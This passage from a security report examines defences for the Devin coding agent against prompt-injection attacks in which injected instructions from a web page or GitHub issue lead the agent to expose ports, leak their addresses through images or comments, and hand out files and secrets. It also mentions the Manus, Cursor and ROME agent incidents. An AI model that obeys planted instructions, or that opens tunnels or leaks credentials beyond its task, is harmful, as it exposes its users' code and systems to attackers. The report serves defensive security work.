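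Approval requests interrupt the user, and an agent working overnight may have to wait until morning for an answer. People who receive many requests tend to want a way to stop them, and Cognition already offers "Allow for this session" and "Always allow" on some of Devin's approval cards. A user who chose "Always allow" for opening ports would restore the automatic tool invocation that Rehberger exploited.

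Those cards cover tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI models to outside services. According to Cognition's release notes for the year, *2026* (2026), customers have been able to set each MCP tool to "Allow", "Needs approval" or "Block" since 12 November. In 2025 expose_port was a command built into Devin, so this setting would not cover it unless Cognition has changed how Devin opens ports. The release notes list no approval step for exposed ports.

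A customer can also try to remove the agent's ability to expose ports. Cognition's Secure mode, offered first to enterprises and now to all organisations, removes Devin's "native internet deployment capabilities". It is unclear from the release note whether these include port exposure. Devin's 2025 prompt listed deployment and port exposure as separate commands, so Secure mode may leave port exposure available.

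### Who can open the address

Some services protect an exposed port only by making its address hard to guess. Cloudflare lists "no authentication mechanism beyond randomly generated URL" among the limitations of its sandbox tunnels. For production, it recommends routing visitors through the developer's own code instead, where the developer can add a login.

A long random address prevents guessing. Replit's development addresses, for example, contain a UUID, a standard identifier whose usual random form has 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values. A program trying a million a second would need about 8 × 10²² years on average to find a particular one. The same program could try all 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older but still common internet addressing system, in about 72 minutes. This is why strangers quickly find an ordinary port left open on a public IP address.

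In Rehberger's attack, Devin sent the attacker the address, so the attacker did not have to guess it. An earlier Devin flaw, CVE-2024-56083, had the same weakness without any prompt injection. Anyone who had a session's address could change the code until Cognition added a login. A secret address works like a password, but it appears in the browser bar whenever someone uses it, people paste it into chats, and servers store it in logs.

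When a login is required, the relay checks the visitor's account before passing any traffic to the machine. According to Replit's *Development URLs*, its addresses are private by default, and only the user and authorised collaborators can open them, even if the link is shared. Replit's documentation is inconsistent about the default, however, because another guide tells users to switch on a "Private development URL" setting. That guide also recommends public addresses for showing work to outsiders. Companies on Replit's enterprise plan can require a login for every development address.

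The protection also depends on who can loosen the rule. Microsoft makes its developer tunnels private to their creator by default, but the creator can allow anonymous visitors by adding an option to a command. A hijacked agent with a shell and a signed-in tunnel program could presumably do the same. Microsoft also shows first-time visitors an anti-phishing page, which protects people who receive a suspicious link but does not stop an attacker, who can click "continue" or skip the page by adding a header to the request.

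Ona, which provides cloud development environments, gives the organisation more control by letting an administrator cap how widely anyone may share a port. The menu marks wider options as "restricted by policy". Ona's Visual Studio Code command normally opens a port only to the person who created the environment and has no option to request public access. But if the runner, the software that operates the environment, is too old to enforce private access, the command opens the port to everyone and shows a warning, which an agent following an attacker's instructions may well ignore.

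A login protects an exposed service only if it requires an account or key that is not on the agent's machine and that the agent cannot replace. Manus's agent gave away the editor's password, and Cursor's agent helped the attacker sign in with a different GitHub account.

For Manus, Rehberger recommended restricting each exposed port to IP addresses that the customer had approved in advance, which Embrace the Red calls "the most obvious practical defense". The relay would then reject connections from any other address, even if the attacker had the right password. The customer must set the list beforehand because, if the agent could supply it when opening the port, the injected text could tell the agent to include the attacker's address.

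An allowlist is inconvenient for some intended users. A phone on a mobile network, an employee working from a hotel or a client reviewing a draft may connect from an address that is not on the list. Cognition already supports IP allowlists for signing in to Devin and for the incoming messages that trigger its automations, but does not mention one for exposed ports in its release notes.

In late 2026, Cognition described Devin's web-app links as private, which suggests that it now restricts who can open them. If the same restriction applies to every port Devin exposes, Rehberger's attacker would reach a login page instead of the files. The restriction matters more now because the links can keep working after Devin finishes a task. In 2025, Devin's machine apparently shut down when the task was complete. Cognition has since changed Devin so that opening a preview address wakes a sleeping machine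 and restarts the servers behind the preview. Users can resume a session for 14 days after it goes to sleep.

### Outgoing connections and images

Rehberger told Cognition to block outgoing connections by default. Cognition has since built the control but left it optional. Cognition's *Security profiles* describes a network policy that lets an administrator list the sites and address ranges Devin's machine may reach, and blocks everything else. The policy covers the browser, shell commands, scripts and software installation. Devin can ask for access to another site, and a user's approval adds it for the session.

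With such a list, Devin could not have opened Rehberger's first page. The protection is weaker if the attacker puts the instructions on a site that the list allows. Many customers will allow GitHub, and Rehberger saw Devin follow instructions placed directly in an issue there. An issue could also describe the attacker's site as a source of debugging tools, which would give Devin a plausible reason to request access and the user a reason to agree. Administrators can prevent users from granting that access by setting a mandatory profile, because approving a site during a session does not override the profile.

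If Devin follows the instructions in a GitHub issue, starts the file server and calls expose_port, the network policy may not stop the tunnel. A filter on outgoing traffic checks the destination of each connection the machine makes, and the tunnel connects to the vendor's relay, not the attacker's address. The filter can therefore stop the tunnel only by blocking the relay.

Blocking the relay may be impossible if the product depends on it. Cognition automatically allows the destinations that Devin needs to function, such as the service that connects it to code repositories. In mid-2025 Cognition told customers who ran Devin inside their own private networks to allow connections to a server named frp-server-0.devin.ai. The name suggests that Devin used FRP, a common program for making tunnels of this kind, but the instructions do not specify whether traffic to exposed ports passed through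 that server. Customers would have to test whether a network policy blocks the tunnel.

The filter can still stop Devin from sending the address to the attacker's server, either from the shell or by opening a page there with the address in the link. But Devin could perhaps post the address as a comment on the GitHub issue, where the attacker could read it. Administrators can limit this by giving the session read-only access to repositories and removing the token that lets Devin use GitHub's other features.

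The network policy does not cover the image that Rehberger used, because the user's own browser requests it and the request does not pass through the filter on Devin's machine. Rehberger advised Manus to use a Content-Security-Policy, a list that a website sends to the browser to restrict where a page may load images and other material from. The browser then does not load images from the attacker's site.

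On 11 November 2026, Cognition added a related control, "Ask before loading external content", which administrators can turn on. Cognition says that images from other sites then load only after the user clicks them. In Rehberger's demonstration, this would have prevented the attacker from learning the address unless the user clicked the image. Like the network policy, the option applies only in sessions whose security profile includes it.

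Customers who run Devin on their own machines, a service Cognition calls Outposts, have to enforce the network policy themselves. Cognition sends the policy to the customer's systems but does not install firewall rules there. Until the customer enforces the policy, Devin can reach whatever those machines can reach, even if the administrator has made the profile mandatory.

The main drawback of a strict list is that it is hard to maintain, because software projects download packages from many places and research tasks lead to sites that nobody can predict. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a similar trade-off in the company's own products. This optional setting limits outgoing requests to reduce the risk of data theft through prompt injection, but OpenAI warns that the setting disables or restricts some useful features.

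### Keeping secrets off the machine

An attacker who gets past every other control can take only what is on the machine or what the machine can reach. Rehberger wanted Cognition to tell customers plainly that a prompt injection could expose any secret on Devin's machine, and that they should not connect Devin to a company's private network. An intruder could use a stolen key or a network connection to move from a temporary machine to the company's other systems.

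Cognition's *Enterprise security* recommends its Secrets feature for passwords and API keys. This is safer than pasting a password into the chat, but a hijacked agent can still read the password because Devin receives stored secrets as environment variables. Cognition also hides known secrets in Devin's command output. This keeps them from being exposed when someone reads or shares the log, but it would not stop a program on the machine from sending the original values elsewhere.

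Short-lived credentials help more, because a thief can use them only until they expire. Cognition's Devin can now sign in to cloud services with temporary identity tokens, so customers no longer have to store permanent keys for those services. Cognition also now runs MCP tools on its own servers instead of the session's machine, which may keep some credentials off that machine entirely. A hijacked agent could still misuse a connected service during the session by asking Cognition's servers to call the tool.

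None of this would have protected the files in Rehberger's demonstration. Devin needs the source code to work on it, so the customer can only limit how much code each session receives. A session with one repository exposes less than a session with all of the company's code, but it is less useful for changes that affect several projects.

### Logs and alerts

Devin's interface shows its commands and other actions in a searchable record, which would help a customer work out afterwards what an attacker had reached. The record helps during an attack only if somebody is watching it. Rehberger warned that his malware could steal secrets within a few milliseconds of connecting. But an attacker browsing a file server by hand takes longer, so a quick alert could still limit the loss.

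Cognition says that unusually high error rates, slowness and failures in its production software trigger alerts for its staff, but a successful port-exposure attack need not cause any of these. Alerts would be more useful for a new public port that nobody requested, or a visitor connecting to it from an unfamiliar network. The vendor is best placed to detect the visitor's connection, because it goes to the vendor's relay and not directly to the customer's machine.

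A firewall alerted Alibaba to its ROME agent's tunnel, which shows why monitoring should be outside the agent's control. For Devin, that would mean monitoring the relay or the surrounding network. Rehberger also recommended security software on the machine itself, though it would have little to detect in this attack.

Anyone who receives an alert should stop the session immediately. Tightening its security profile may not be enough, because Cognition applies new network rules to an existing session only when its machine next wakes or restarts.

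### What the vendors have confirmed

Cognition has adopted much of Rehberger's advice on outgoing connections and now has a control for external images, but customers have to turn on both protections themselves. Its release notes do not announce a fix for the port-exposure attack, though release notes can omit security changes. Adversa AI's risk profile relies on Rehberger's 2025 tests, so neither source shows whether the original attack would still work.

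Less is known about Manus, which had made no clear commitment to specific fixes by August 2025. Manus isolates each task's machine from the others, but this does not determine who can connect to a port the agent opens. Repeating Rehberger's demonstration on a current account, first with the default settings and then with each available restriction switched on, would directly test both products.
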